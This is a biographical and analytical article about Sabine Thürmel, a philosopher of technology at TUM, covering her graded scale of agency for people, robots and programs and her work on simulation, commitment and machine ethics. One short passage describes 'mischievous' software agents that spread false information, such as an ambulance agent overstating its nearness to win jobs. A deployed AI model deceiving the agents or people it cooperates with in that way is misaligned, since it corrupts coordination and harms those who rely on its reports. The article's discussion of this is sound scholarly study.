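# Sabine Thürmel, philosopher of technology at the Technical University of Munich

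## Her career and teaching in Munich

Sabine Thürmel is a philosopher of technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where she took her doctorate in 2013 and taught as recently as the winter of 2025–26. She studies in what sense robots and computer programs can act, whether alone or together with people. She proposes a scale with several dimensions, on which an entity can have more or less capacity to act. The public record of her career is thin and consists mostly of the affiliations on her papers, a short online profile and TUM's course lists.

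Thürmel writes about software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, or pursue a set goal, with some independence. Computer scientists define the term in many ways, but Thürmel noted in the *Proceedings IACAP 2011* (2011) that all the definitions include mechanisms for persistence, autonomy, interactivity and flexibility. A bidding program in an online auction, for example, has each of these in a modest form. Once a buyer has set a maximum price, the program keeps running while the buyer sleeps, chooses when to bid, responds to the other bidders and changes its offer as the price moves.

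If several buyers use such programs, the programs form a multi-agent system, in which agents with local knowledge interact to solve a problem or simulate a group. Each program has access to its own buyer's limit but not to the others', and their bids determine the final price. Multi-agent systems can also run purely as simulations. In *Participation in Smart Systems*, Thürmel gives the example of crowd simulations that help planners work out how to evacuate people.

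The programs, the buyers, the sellers and the company that runs the auction form a socio-technical system, in which people and technical devices work together and shape what each other can do. The program can bid only because a person gave it a limit. With the program, the person can take part in an auction at three in the morning, and may well bid differently after learning that most of the rivals are machines. The term also covers much larger systems, such as a city's transport network or a national power grid.

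### The doctorate

The earliest documented work of Thürmel's academic career is a three-page extended abstract, "The Evolution of Software Agents as Digital Objects". She wrote it for the July 2011 conference of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) in Aarhus, Denmark. The *Proceedings IACAP 2011* lists her affiliation as the Graduate Center of the TUM School of Education.

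TUM's school of education housed much of the university's humanities and social sciences, which may explain why a paper about what kind of object a computer program is came from there. By 2014 the chairs for philosophy of science, sociology of science and business ethics all belonged to the school, according to *Angebote für Studium und Lehre* (2014), a course brochure from the Carl von Linde-Akademie, the TUM institute that taught these subjects to students of other disciplines. Graduate centers at TUM support doctoral candidates, so the affiliation fits a doctorate in progress, but the abstract does not state her position.

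She completed her doctorate in 2013. The Munich publisher Verlag Dr. Hut published the dissertation that year as a 243-page book, *Die partizipative Wende: ein multidimensionales, graduelles Konzept der Handlungsfähigkeit menschlicher und nichtmenschlicher Akteure* ("The participatory turn: a multidimensional, gradual concept of the capacity to act of human and non-human actors"). Its library subject headings include computer simulation, multi-agent systems, service robots, cyborgs and participation. In the book, Thürmel expanded the scale of agency she had first proposed in a 2012 conference paper.

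A limited search found nothing about her earlier studies, any work in industry or the examiners of her dissertation. Her papers cite Klaus Mainzer, who held TUM's chair for philosophy of science while she was writing. The 2011 abstract refers to a book of his on robotics and artificial intelligence in connection with smart power grids, and Thürmel later took a definition of cyber-physical systems from him. These are computer systems that observe their surroundings through sensors and act on them. The citations do not establish whether he supervised her.

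### Philosophy at a technical university

*Participation in Smart Systems* lists Thürmel's affiliation as the Munich Center for Technology in Society, a research center at TUM, instead of her earlier one, the School of Education's graduate center. The paper came out of a workshop and is undated, but she last checked several of its web links on 24 November 2013, so the finished version dates from that day or later.

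The Munich Center developed alongside an older institute, the Carl von Linde-Akademie. TUM opened the Akademie on 3 May 2004 as a central institute of the university, with an endowment from Linde AG to mark the company's 125th anniversary. Its namesake, Carl von Linde (1842–1934), had been professor of the theory of machines at the Munich polytechnic that later became TUM. The Akademie aimed to teach engineers and scientists to look beyond their own subject. It offered seminars and lectures in ethics, risk, communication and similar fields, which students could usually count towards their degrees. Professors taught some of the courses, and lecturers from business, the media and cultural institutions taught others.

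The university had to explain more than once why philosophy should be part of this. The Carl von Linde-Akademie (2010) pointed out that Adam Smith, the founder of economics, had held a chair of moral philosophy, and argued that philosophers still study the principles of knowledge and the connections between disciplines so that people can decide and act responsibly. On that view, logic, ethics and the foundations of science belong together. When TUM appointed Stefania Centrone professor of philosophy and philosophy of science, it argued in more practical terms that it could not achieve lasting success in what it calls "Human-centered Engineering" without philosophical perspectives on new technology.

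Mainzer became director of the Akademie in 2008, when he took up the chair for philosophy of science. According to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Klaus Mainzer*, he had trained in mathematics, physics and philosophy and spent the previous twenty years at the University of Augsburg, where he was founding director of an institute for interdisciplinary informatics. From then on, the directorship and the chair were closely linked. A master's programme in the philosophy of science and technology followed in 2011. Computing was thus close to the center of philosophy at TUM while Thürmel was working on her doctorate.

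TUM set up the Munich Center in 2012 as part of its strategy for the Excellence Initiative, a national funding competition for German universities. Mainzer was the founding director. By 2014 the sociologist Sabine Maasen had succeeded him, while he continued to run the Akademie. The Center researched how science, technology and society influence one another, and the Akademie was its teaching arm for the whole university.

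Some of the Center's research was close to Thürmel's interests. The Carl von Linde-Akademie described a project on socio-technical systems and robotics that explored how older people might keep working from home or nearby with the help of robots. It also described a project on brain-inspired computer designs and the ethical questions raised by increasingly autonomous systems. The Center used "sociotechnical systems" mainly for large infrastructure (transport, water and energy supply, and communication networks). Thürmel's examples include such infrastructure, especially smart power grids, but she focuses on the programs inside it and how they coordinate with one another and with people.

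It is unclear how and when the Center and the Akademie ended, since no account turned up. TUM now has a Department of Science, Technology and Society, which is part of the School of Social Sciences and Technology according to TUM's *June 24-27*, a notice about a philosophy of technology conference. The department's staff page still lists visiting professors of the "former MCTS" (the Center's initials), with dates up to the end of 2021. This suggests that the department took over at least part of the Center. Many of the philosophy courses the department lists have numbers beginning with CLA, which seem to be left over from the Akademie's initials.

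### Conference work and teaching since the doctorate

In June 2017 Thürmel took part in the conference of the Society for Philosophy and Technology at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The programme from SPT (2017) lists her as one of 52 members of the programme committee. It also lists her paper "Online Dispute Resolution based on Smart Contracts". A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically, for instance by releasing a payment when a delivery arrives. In her subtitle, she calls the case an example of "disintermediation", the removal of go-betweens, and of the disruption of a socio-technical system. The programme has no abstract explaining her argument, but the topic extends her interest in software agents to law and commerce.

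Her profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists her as a part-time senior lecturer at TUM. It gives her areas of specialisation as the philosophy of technology, the philosophy of action, the ethics of artificial intelligence, and machine ethics, which concerns how machines themselves might follow ethical rules. The profile is undated and includes no career history, so it does not show when she took up the post.

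The most recent evidence of her teaching is TUM's *Courses* page, which lists her course "Collective Action in Sociotechnical Systems" for the winter semester of 2025–26, with 1.5 teaching hours a week and three credits. It was part of the special subject "Philosophy of Science and Technology" in the bachelor's degree in computer science, and TUM recommended it for the third and fourth semesters, so her students were learning to build the kind of system she writes about. The other courses that winter ranged from intuitionistic logic to the ethics of generative AI and nature conservation.

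Thürmel does not appear on the list for the summer of 2026, and a search for the course title found no listing for the winter of 2026–27. This is weak evidence that she has stopped teaching, because the philosophy courses change from one semester to the next and another lecturer from the winter list, Slanitz, is also missing from the summer one. A lecturer named Durt taught a course on a related topic that summer, "Agentic AI, Agents, and Shared Agency", also for three credits.

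The July 2026 version of the department's staff page does not list Thürmel, but this does not show that she has left. The page also omits Durt and another lecturer, Sandmann, who were both teaching that summer, so it evidently does not cover everyone who gives courses.

### Publications and collaborators

Her main publications are one book and a handful of short papers:

- 2011: "The Evolution of Software Agents as Digital Objects", extended abstract, in *Proceedings IACAP 2011*, pages 74–76.
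- 2012: "A Multi-dimensional Agency Concept for Social Computing Systems", in the proceedings of a joint world congress of IACAP and AISB, a British society for artificial intelligence research, pages 87–91. "Social computing system" is her term for software that models or coordinates interaction among human or artificial agents.
- 2013: *Die partizipative Wende*, dissertation, Verlag Dr. Hut, 243 pages.
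- Undated, November 2013 or later: "Participation in Smart Systems", workshop paper.
- 2015: "The Participatory Turn", with the subtitle "A Multidimensional Gradual Agency Concept for Human and Non-human Actors", a chapter in *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Springer, Philosophical Studies Series, volume 122. This is the fullest statement of her scale in English.
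- 2018: "Potentiality and Actuality of Sociotechnical Environments", in the *Proceedings of the XXIII World Congress of Philosophy*, volume 64, pages 83–87. It deals with computer simulation and with how a program's potential becomes actual.

Thürmel is the sole author of all six, and no co-authored work has been found. Her documented collaborations are with editors and conference organisers. Charles Ess and Ruth Hagengruber edited the 2011 proceedings, according to the library entry for another paper in the volume, *Operational Images* (2011). Hagengruber, a philosopher at the University of Paderborn, later sat on the Munich Center's scientific advisory board. The editors of the 2012 volume were Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, Antonino Rotolo, Giovanni Sartor, Judith Simon and Clara Smith. Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher who has also written on the ethics of social robots, edited the 2015 book.

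Several of these people met Thürmel again at the 2017 SPT conference in Darmstadt. Simon and Misselhorn served on its programme committee, as did Christoph Hubig and the sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, both of whose work she draws on. In the 2018 paper, she uses Hubig's account of technology as a medium. Schulz-Schaeffer and Werner Rammert had proposed a graded concept of agency, which Thürmel set out to replace with a scale of several dimensions.

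## Her scale for the agency of people, robots and programs

Thürmel developed her scale in the 2012 paper, the dissertation and the 2015 chapter "The Participatory Turn". The dissertation was evidently her second, since her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists doctorates from TUM in both 1989 and 2013.

The "turn" in the chapter's title is a change in how people and machines divide work. Thürmel argues that software agents used to be mere tools and are now partners in interaction. They participate when they communicate with others inside a computer-mediated organisation that pursues a predefined goal. In one of her examples, software agents coordinate emergency services through a kind of electronic market, and people step in to settle conflicts that the formal rules do not cover. Describing such a team requires terms that fit every member, though the members are very unequal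 because people and programs have different cognitive systems, different degrees of freedom and experiences that only partly overlap.

### Two earlier accounts of technical agency

In Thürmel's view, Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, was the first to attribute agency to both people and things. With Michel Callon and other colleagues he developed actor-network theory, which uses a single vocabulary for both. It calls anything that makes a difference to what happens an "actant". One of Latour's best-known articles is about an automatic door-closer, which does work a porter would otherwise do. Actants draw one another into networks, and some networks become so stable that people stop noticing them. Latour aims to make these networks visible again and reconstruct how they formed.

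Thürmel considers this concept of agency too flat. She also points out that smart technology and agent systems are missing from Latour's studies, which may explain why he thinks of technology mostly as tools. More importantly, he looks only at systems in use. For Thürmel, agency is a potential and action is its exercise, and the two are hard to tell apart in a study that starts from what actually happened.

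Latour's defenders could answer that his symmetry is a rule of method. Under this rule, researchers don't decide in advance which participants matter, but they may still conclude that a pilot contributed far more than a seat belt. However, the rule is little help to an engineer choosing between two designs before either has run, and Thürmel wants a concept that engineers can use too.

The graded concept of agency from Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer is closer to her position. The two sociologists ask under what conditions people can attribute agency to something, whether it is a machine, an animal or a human being. Their answer has three levels and draws on a model of human action by the British sociologist Anthony Giddens:

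- Causality: the entity has an effect, which can range from a brief irritation to a permanent restructuring.
- Contingency: it could also have done otherwise, either by picking from preset options or by generating an action itself.
- Intentionality: it is capable of rational, self-reflective behaviour.

Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, argues for a concept of agency that people, machines and programs share, departing from the ordinary view that action is where the humans are. He later gave the example of an intelligent air traffic system, in which pilots, controllers, instruments and software all contribute to a safe landing. He calls the agency of the technical participants a "practical fiction". People treat the machine as if it acted, and this has real consequences because they build and use it accordingly.

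Thürmel objects that this approach also takes snapshots of systems in use and ignores how individual capabilities develop, even through simple trial-and-error learning. It also draws a sharp line between human agency, which it treats as real, and technical agency, which it treats as only a fiction. She finds this fiction "somewhat vague".

Rammert is closer to her on the role of design than this criticism suggests, since he wrote that the fiction helps people build technical agents as well as describe them. Her point about learning is stronger, because a snapshot would show no difference between two bidding programs that place the same bid today, even if only one of them will bid better tomorrow.

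### Levels of abstraction instead of a fiction

Thürmel replaces the fiction with the "level of abstraction", a concept she borrows from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information. A level of abstraction is a set of typed variables, each with a fixed range of possible values, through which someone observes a system. In an online auction, the seller's level might contain only the amount and time of each bid. The programmer's level would add the buyer's limit and the bidding strategy, and a lawyer's might include who authorised the program to bid. Thürmel likewise notes that the system designer, the sociologist and the legal engineer can each have a different level for the same system.

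Suppose one of the variables records whether an entity chooses between alternatives. The statement "the program chose the lower offer" then gives the value of that variable. An analyst can say this without pretending anything or implying anything about the program's inner life. The analyst can also keep the same variables when the system changes, for example when a program moves from a test environment to live operation or a person takes over from a software agent.

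The approach also considers how systems are designed. Designers often begin with a metaphor from biology, sociology or economics. Neural networks, electronic auctions and swarm intelligence, in which many simple programs solve a problem by following local rules, all began this way. The designers turn the metaphor into a conceptual model of the behaviour they want, and then into a software specification. Thürmel argues that the more observers know about this model, the better they can predict what the system can do.

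Floridi's method requires analysts to state which observations they will count. Two people who disagree about whether a program acts can then check whether they disagree about the observations or about the choice of variables. A sceptic could object that choosing the variables is itself a practical decision, so the method only moves the fiction into that choice. This is partly right, because the method cannot prove that a program is an agent.

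### The four dimensions

Thürmel's variables for agency are activity, adaptivity, interaction and the personification of others. She divides each into levels, but offers the divisions only as examples that analysts can adjust to the systems they are comparing.

The activity level describes how far an entity's behaviour originates in the entity itself. An entity must be at least reactive to count as an agent.

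| Activity level | What the entity does | Thürmel's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing by itself | Hammers, nails, road bumps |
| Semi-active | Runs through a fixed behaviour once started | Hydraulic pumps, compilers, basic help assistants |
| Reactive | Gives the same output for the same input | Heating systems, swarm intelligence systems |
| Active | Perceives, plans and acts, choosing between alternatives | Automatic bidding agents in high-frequency trading, robots |
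| Proactive | Also predicts what others will do, and replans | Traffic control systems, emergency coordination |
| Goal-setting | Sets its own goals and pursues them, monitoring and controlling itself | Humans |

Most of the examples are easy to place, but ant colony optimisation, a method that searches for good routes by imitating ants, is awkward. Thürmel classes it as a reactive system, although the simulated ants choose their paths partly at random, so the same input can lead to different routes.

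Adaptivity is the ability to change one's observable characteristics in response to the environment. Thürmel calls this the "plasticity of the phenotype", a phrase from biology. Completely rigid entities are at the bottom of the scale, followed by those capable of simple conditioning. Entities that learn from past experience and plan accordingly rank higher. Human beings can also reflect on their experience and revise their long-term strategies and goals.

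Interaction means coordination through communication. At the lowest level, entities do not communicate at all, and at the next they only leave messages for one another, as on a bulletin board. Hard-wired cooperation comes third. The fourth level is structured communication, as in an electronic auction, where a script determines what a bidder can say and when. The highest level is ad hoc communication, in which the participants can exchange anything the situation requires.

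Thürmel also describes how the relationship between people and technical agents can vary. A cyborg has a fixed relationship with the devices in its body, while a person can take off an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the body. People delegate tasks to mailbots and newsbots. In some multi-agent systems, people and programs work together as flexible partners.

The last dimension, the personification of others, is the agent's own ability to treat others as having dispositions, goals or a mind. It does not refer to the human habit of seeing minds in machines, although Thürmel draws on writers who discuss that habit, including the legal scholar Gunther Teubner and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Teubner describes personification as a way of coping with uncertainty about who or what the other party is. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting something's behaviour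 by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Thürmel asks whether a technical agent can do something similar.

At the lowest level of personification, an agent assumes that another is disposed to behave in a certain way. Thürmel finds this in game theory and in the "minimal models of the mind" that some roboticists use. For the higher levels, she draws on research on apes and children by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues. Chimpanzees understand what others perceive and want, but apparently lack the full human understanding of belief and desire. They help others with practical tasks but are less inclined to share food or offer useful information. In one experiment, working together encouraged children, but not chimpanzees, to share equally. Infants can take part in shared actions because they understand others as intentional agents. Understanding others as "mental actors",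 with minds of their own, makes collective action possible. Thürmel thinks engineers can learn from this research, though she does not expect machines to develop as humans did.

### Acting alone and together

Thürmel derives individual agency from the first two dimensions, activity and adaptivity. Entities low on both only behave, but to act, an entity must be able to learn and adapt. She takes this condition from the sociologist Peter Kappelhoff, who describes an actor as a complex adaptive system that processes information by rules and solves problems by adapting. An ordinary heating system only behaves, because it switches on whenever the room gets cold, however often the residents then open a window. A bidding agent acts if it changes its strategy after losing several auctions.

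The requirement fits her criticism that Rammert's snapshots leave out learning. It also lets her distinguish acting from behaving without mentioning consciousness, so some machines count as acting, as people do.

The criterion produces some odd cases, however. A chess program that learned from millions of games but no longer changes may plan several moves ahead, yet it learns nothing from its defeats. A person with severe amnesia may also be unable to learn from yesterday's mistakes, but few people would deny that this person acts. Thürmel could reply that the condition concerns how an entity developed. The person would then meet it, having learned while growing up, and so would the chess program if its training counts as development. But a program written entirely by hand would only behave, even if it made exactly the same moves.

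Joint agency also requires interaction and, for more demanding forms of cooperation, personification. Members of a swarm can coordinate by following simple local rules, without having a model of one another. In ad hoc cooperation, partners share plans and redistribute work as they go, so they must have some idea of what the others can do. Thürmel distinguishes joint, shared and collective action by how well the participants understand one another. The capacities she finds in great apes support joint action, seeing others as intentional agents supports shared action, and understanding them as mental actors supports collective action.

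### A worked example

Each type of entity has a maximum value on each of the four dimensions. Thürmel collects these maximums in a tuple, an ordered list that marks a point in a four-dimensional space. Each individual member of the type also has its own time-stamped tuple, which records what it is doing at that moment. None of the individual's values can exceed the type's maximum on the same dimension. A sleeping person, for example, sets no goals and talks to nobody, but still belongs to a type with the highest maximum on every dimension.

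The table below places three types of entity on her scale. Placements marked "hers" are Thürmel's own, and those marked "illustration" are inferred from her definitions.

| | Heating system | Automatic bidding agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Reactive (hers) | Active (hers) | Goal-setting (hers) |
| Adaptivity | Rigid (illustration) | Learns from experience (hers) | Revises long-term goals by reflection (hers) |
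| Interaction | None (illustration) | Follows a script (hers, for electronic auctions) | Ad hoc (illustration) |
| Personification of others | None (illustration) | Simple dispositions, if it models its rivals (illustration) | Understands others as mental actors (hers) |

Numbering the levels described above from 1 at the bottom gives the heating system the tuple (3, 1, 1, 1), the bidding agent (4, 3, 4, 2) and the human (6, 4, 5, 5). On the three-level scale of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, the bidding agent would be at the level of contingency. Thürmel's tuple also shows that the agent learns, that its communication is scripted and that it has only a crude idea of its rivals.

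### How well the scale holds up

The numbers only rank the levels. A human's total of 20 and a heating system's total of 6 therefore don't mean that a human has a little over three times the agency. The step from passive to semi-active may not be as large as the step from proactive to goal-setting, and splitting one level in two would change the totals.

Many pairs of entities cannot be ranked overall. A swarm whose members cooperate by hard-wired signals ranks higher than an isolated self-driving car on interaction but lower on activity, so neither has more agency in general. This is reasonable for a scheme meant to describe how entities differ, but it means that "gradual agency" gives each entity a profile rather than a single degree of agency.

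The dimensions also overlap. Proactive entities anticipate the behaviour of others, and the lowest level of personification is to assume that others are disposed to behave in certain ways. It is hard to see how an entity could anticipate behaviour without assuming such dispositions. A traffic control system that predicts where drivers will go seems to personify them, at least minimally. Yet Thürmel classes such systems as proactive while holding that most technical agents have no capacity for personification. Goal-setting and the highest level of adaptivity overlap similarly, since in both an entity reviews its own conduct.

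She could reply that a program can predict traffic from statistics alone, without attributing a disposition to anyone, but she would then need a stricter definition of the lowest level of personification. She could also say that a descriptive scheme does not need independent dimensions, since doctors record both height and weight even though they are related. But height and weight are related as a matter of fact, whereas anticipation and personification seem to be related by definition, so an analyst who scores both may be counting one ability twice.

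She does not use the levels quite consistently. The 2015 chapter gives automatic bidding agents as an example of active entities, but elsewhere she says they may perform proactive actions. She also defines the proactive level differently there, as self-reflective choice, without mentioning the prediction of others. The adjustable levels are only a partial defence. They explain why one analyst might use six levels and another four, but analysts who want to compare results still need to agree on what each level means.

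Thürmel wrote in 2015 that technical agents mostly interacted through predefined scripts, that ad hoc communication often remained a technical challenge, and that most agents had no capacity for personification. Agents built on large language models have made these statements out of date. They communicate with people and with one another in ordinary language, without a script, and divide up work as they go. In a negotiation, such an agent can describe what the other side probably wants and change its offer accordingly. On a scale of observable capacities, this ability ranks well above assuming a simple disposition, whether or not the agent understands anything.

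Her other two dimensions are harder to apply to these agents. A language-model agent can break a task into smaller goals, but a person usually sets the overall task, so it is debatable whether the agent reaches the goal-setting level. Adaptivity is also hard to judge, because many of these agents adjust to new information during a task while the underlying model stays fixed. The scale is useful here because it treats these abilities separately, so an agent can be close to the human level in communication and much further from it in setting its own goals.

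These systems are a bigger problem for her claim that knowing a system's design reveals its potential. The claim works well for an auction program whose rules somebody wrote down, but developers train a language model instead of specifying its behaviour rule by rule, and they discover many of its abilities only by testing it. Its maximum tuple is therefore an estimate that they may have to revise. Thürmel did expect new capabilities to emerge in technical systems over time, but this makes observing systems in use more important than her criticism of Latour and Rammert suggests.

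### Later use of the framework

Thürmel returned to the framework in her 2018 World Congress paper. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, she introduced multidimensional, gradual agency to explain action and interaction in socio-technical environments.

A limited search found no work by another author that demonstrably builds on her scale. Others have taken up similar questions. Zafari (2022), in *Agency in Sociotechnical Systems*, studied how people and artificial agents collaborate at work and argued that a clear notion of agency matters for trust, users' acceptance of machines and ethics. The shared subject alone is not evidence that Zafari drew on Thürmel.

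## Simulation, commitment and machine ethics in her papers

In the 2011 extended abstract, Thürmel answered the question of what kind of object a software agent is. The abstract was printed in *The Computational Turn*, the proceedings of the Aarhus conference, a year before she published the first version of her scale.

### Software agents as digital objects

The abstract starts with a short history of software agents. The first were interface agents, which helped a user operate a computer or acted on the user's behalf. Later agents were more independent. They appeared in single-player video games, then alongside human players in online worlds such as World of Warcraft, and eventually inside networks of devices such as smart grids. By 2011 they were common in online auctions. Thürmel already described them as interaction partners, the idea behind her later "participatory turn".

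She then describes how an idea becomes a running agent, a process she calls concretization. A programmer turns a general concept, such as an electronic auction, into a program. A compiler translates the program into instructions a machine can execute, and when the machine runs them, each agent exists as a separate process. The concept is an abstract object, since many programs can implement it. Thürmel holds that the program is abstract too, because it can also take more than one concrete form.

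This makes it hard to say when two things are the same program. A company might have one source text for its bidding agent, two computers that run it and a hundred copies bidding at once, so it could reasonably claim to have one program or a hundred. Thürmel argues that any useful account of a program's identity must consider how the program relates to:

- its concretizations
- the text or diagram that specifies it
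- the environments in which it could run
- its running copies.

(She announces three relations but lists these four.) She adapted the approach from the philosopher Maria Reicher-Marek, who had asked what exactly copyright protects.

The abstract does not explain how to weigh the relations when they give different answers. But Thürmel writes that developers may test a program in a simulated environment and then use the identical program in real time, so for her a change of surroundings does not create a new program. Her later work on simulation builds on this remark.

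### The same program in a test and in a disaster

Her World Congress of Philosophy paper, published in 2018, begins with computer simulations, which she describes as a link between theory and experiment. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, simulations show how the actual and the potential can be connected. She explains this with an idea from Christoph Hubig that she had also discussed in her 2015 chapter.

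Hubig describes technology as a medium with two tiers. The first consists of the ends a technology makes possible, and the second of the ends people realise when they use it. On his account, a technical system remains a potential until people see it as relevant to what they are doing and make it part of a concrete situation. Thürmel applies this to software, placing a program's specification in the first tier and each run of the program in the second.

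Thürmel also distinguishes what she calls virtual actuality from real actuality, because a program exists in time but not in space and can therefore run in very different settings. A program has virtual actuality in a test environment and real actuality when it controls events in the world. She points out that a plane crash in a simulator is very different from a real one.

Her main example is again the electronic market for emergency services. Researchers had built demonstrators of such systems, and she considers what changes if one is put into real use. In the example, every ambulance has its own software agent. When someone reports a casualty, each agent bids for the job by estimating its ambulance's travel time, and the lowest estimate wins.

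In the demonstrator, the casualties and roads are simulated and all the participants are software agents. If an agent underestimates its travel time, the only result is a worse score. The developers can change the bidding rule and simulate the same earthquake again.

After a real earthquake, the same winning bid sends a crew across a damaged city. The same error may lead to a death, and nobody can rerun the event. People also take part in the real response, and they may have to step in when two hospitals claim the same crew.

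The distinction matters for judging the agent because its capacity to act is the same in a test as in live use, but its actions differ. A test can show that the agent tends to underestimate travel times, which is a fact about its capacity, but only the live system can leave an injured person waiting. Thürmel thinks that ethicists of technology in particular should distinguish agency from action, and this example supports her. Without the distinction, an ethicist could overlook a dangerous flaw found in testing because it had caused no real harm, or treat a simulated death like a real one.

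A good test result is also limited evidence of how the system will perform outside the laboratory. Thürmel urges great care in transferring laboratory findings, because people can see others as "valuable peers" as well as social tools. An ambulance crew might refuse to leave a frightened child for a call that the system ranks higher, and a test with only software agents might never produce that situation.

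Simulated worlds can also mislead. Brey (1999), writing about virtual reality, pointed out that developers choose which features of the world to include and build in assumptions about cause and effect that may be hard to verify. His example was the city-building game SimCity, with its assumptions about poverty and crime. His references include a 1994 paper on the ethics of virtual reality, which the online portal Philosophie.ch attributes to Sabine Thürmel.

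The line between virtual and real is less sharp than it appears in the ambulance example. A crowd simulation controls nothing outside the computer, but planners may widen an exit because of it. Thürmel acknowledges that simulations can suggest ways to change social behaviour. Her distinction therefore works best for a program's direct effects. Judging the indirect effects also requires asking who relied on the simulation and whether they had good reason to.

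### Commitments in smart systems

"Participation in Smart Systems" is about what the members of such a team can expect of one another. It is one of ten papers in *Proceedings of the Sintelnet WG5 Workshop on Crowd Intelligence*, edited by Poblet, Noriega and Plaza (2014). The workshop took place in Barcelona on 8 and 9 January 2014, and the editors published the proceedings online on 25 April. Thürmel must have revised her text in between, since she responds to a comment that Noriega made after the workshop.

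She argues that both humans and nonhumans can commit to taking part in distributed problem solving. She writes about "smart systems", networks of devices that sense their surroundings, make decisions and act on them. Citing the sociologist Johannes Weyer, she notes that people who hand control to autonomous machines have fewer options and increasingly have to adapt to the machines. Adapting is difficult because the machines may be adapting at the same time. Commitments can help by making each participant's behaviour more predictable.

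Thürmel writes that in most applications of the time, software agents' commitment to a goal was "hard-wired". The agents could divide the work and choose suitable means without a central controller, but they could not abandon the goal. Agents have more freedom if their commitments can change while the program is running.

She draws on a 2013 talk by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie to describe what such commitments might be. Pacherie distinguished individual commitments, which depend on one another but rest on practical rationality, from joint commitments, which rest on social norms and bring obligations and entitlements.

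Two cyclists on the same road, for example, may take turns riding in front because this saves them both energy. Each has an individual commitment to the arrangement, and either can leave without wronging the other. If they have agreed to ride to the next town together, they have a joint commitment, and either has grounds for complaint if left behind.

Thürmel thinks that people can have both individual and joint commitments, while the technical agents of the time could have individual commitments but not necessarily joint ones. She leaves open whether "synthetic social norms" could create real obligations outside a virtual environment. For instance, the designers of the ambulance market might write a rule that an agent must compensate the others if it abandons a job. This rule works much like an obligation inside the simulation, but it is much less clear that a program would owe anything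 to a hospital outside it.

Even without joint commitments, an agent can have some independence in its dealings with others. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who study trust and delegation, call this social autonomy and divide it into two components. Realization autonomy is an agent's discretion over how to carry out a task. An ambulance agent has it if it can choose its own route. Meta-level autonomy is the ability to negotiate or change the delegation itself. The agent also has this if it can hand the job to another ambulance when a bridge is closed.

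Thürmel suggests that some existing software agents may have had social autonomy, which she calls "proto-social behaviour". She adds that they did not need a belief-desire-intention design, in which a program stores explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Her suggestion is plausible, but it is untested because she does not name an agent that had both components.

### Whether a hard-wired agent can commit

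Her thesis seems to conflict with her description of most existing agents. In everyday speech, being committed to something means sticking with it when one could give it up, which is why we don't say that a train is committed to its rails. If a designer has permanently fixed an agent's goal, it seems more natural to say that the designer made the commitment and the program carries it out.

This objection holds for joint commitments. A program that cannot abandon its goal has not accepted an obligation to anyone, so its partners have nothing to release it from. Thürmel does not claim otherwise. In 2015 she suggested, as future work, extending her framework to commitments using ideas from Stephen Darwall, a philosopher who explains obligations through the demands people can make of one another.

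Commitment in the individual sense is less demanding. It requires an agent to settle on a task for practical reasons, plan around it and take account of what others are doing. An agent can do this with particular tasks even when its overall goal is fixed. The ambulance agent cannot drop the aim of getting casualties to hospital, but no designer decided that it would answer a particular call at 3:40. It won that job by bidding, so the other agents turned to different calls, and it will keep the job unless something important changes. The agent therefore has a commitment in the individual sense, which it can revoke.

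This answer requires some meta-level autonomy. A simulated ant that follows the same local rule throughout the run never takes on a task that it could hand back. Calling it "committed" adds nothing to the fact that its designers gave it a rule. Thürmel's thesis is therefore defensible for agents that can accept and return tasks, but there are fewer of these than the paper's opening claim suggests.

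### Deceptive agents and ethical agents

Cooperation can also fail because a participant is dishonest. Thürmel notes that programmers can build "mischievous" software agents that spread false information when it suits them. An ambulance agent of this kind could claim to be closer than it is in order to win a job. This fits her view that multi-agent systems are useful for studying negligence, crime and the deliberate misreading of norms.

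Her aside that humans are the only living things that behave like this is doubtful. Fork-tailed drongos, an African bird species, give false alarm calls to scare other animals away from food. The study she cites examines a different question, how 18-month-old children understand false beliefs when helping someone.

To describe how far software agents can be ethical, Thürmel uses the philosopher James Moor's 2006 classification. Moor explained it for a general audience in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). The table below combines the definitions and examples from that article with the examples from Thürmel's paper.

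| Class | Definition | Moor's example | Thürmel's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments | Software agents used as mere tools |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design includes ethical considerations, typically safety or security | Cash machines, collision warnings in aircraft | Electronic auction systems, if their internal functions promote ethical behaviour or prevent unethical behaviour |
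| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories | Disaster management systems, if they represent ethics explicitly and act on that knowledge |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgments and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | Normal adult humans | None |

Whether Thürmel's example is an explicit ethical agent depends largely on the condition she attaches to it. In a market that gives every job to the nearest ambulance, the designers have decided that speed matters most, and the program contains no ethical principle to weigh against another. Such a system is at most an implicit agent. An explicit one might have a rule to treat the worst injured first, and a way to resolve conflicts between that rule and the aim of saving as many people as possible. Thürmel offers no evidence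 that the demonstrators worked like this. Moor also thought that robots might one day distribute aid fairly after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, but in 2009 he still called sophisticated explicit agents futuristic.

Thürmel considers it open to discussion whether any software agent will ever be a full ethical agent. She quotes a passage from Moor's 2006 article that describes such an agent as able to make ethical judgments and give reasonable justifications for them. In 2009, Moor wrote that explicit ethical agents could often justify their judgments too, and he distinguished full agents by their consciousness, intentionality and free will. This difference has become important because language models can now argue for an ethical judgment at length. Their arguments are some evidence that a machine can meet the standard Thürmel quotes, but they do not establish that it is conscious.

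Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, judged that most current AI applications, from self-driving cars to content filters, are implicit agents because their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. This fits a content filter with fixed rules better than it fits a language model, which learns much of its behaviour in training and can discuss value conflicts that nobody listed in advance.

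Thürmel also imagines a matching series of unethical agents, which could serve as characters in entertainment or educational games. Moor gives real examples of such agents, such as a computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam.

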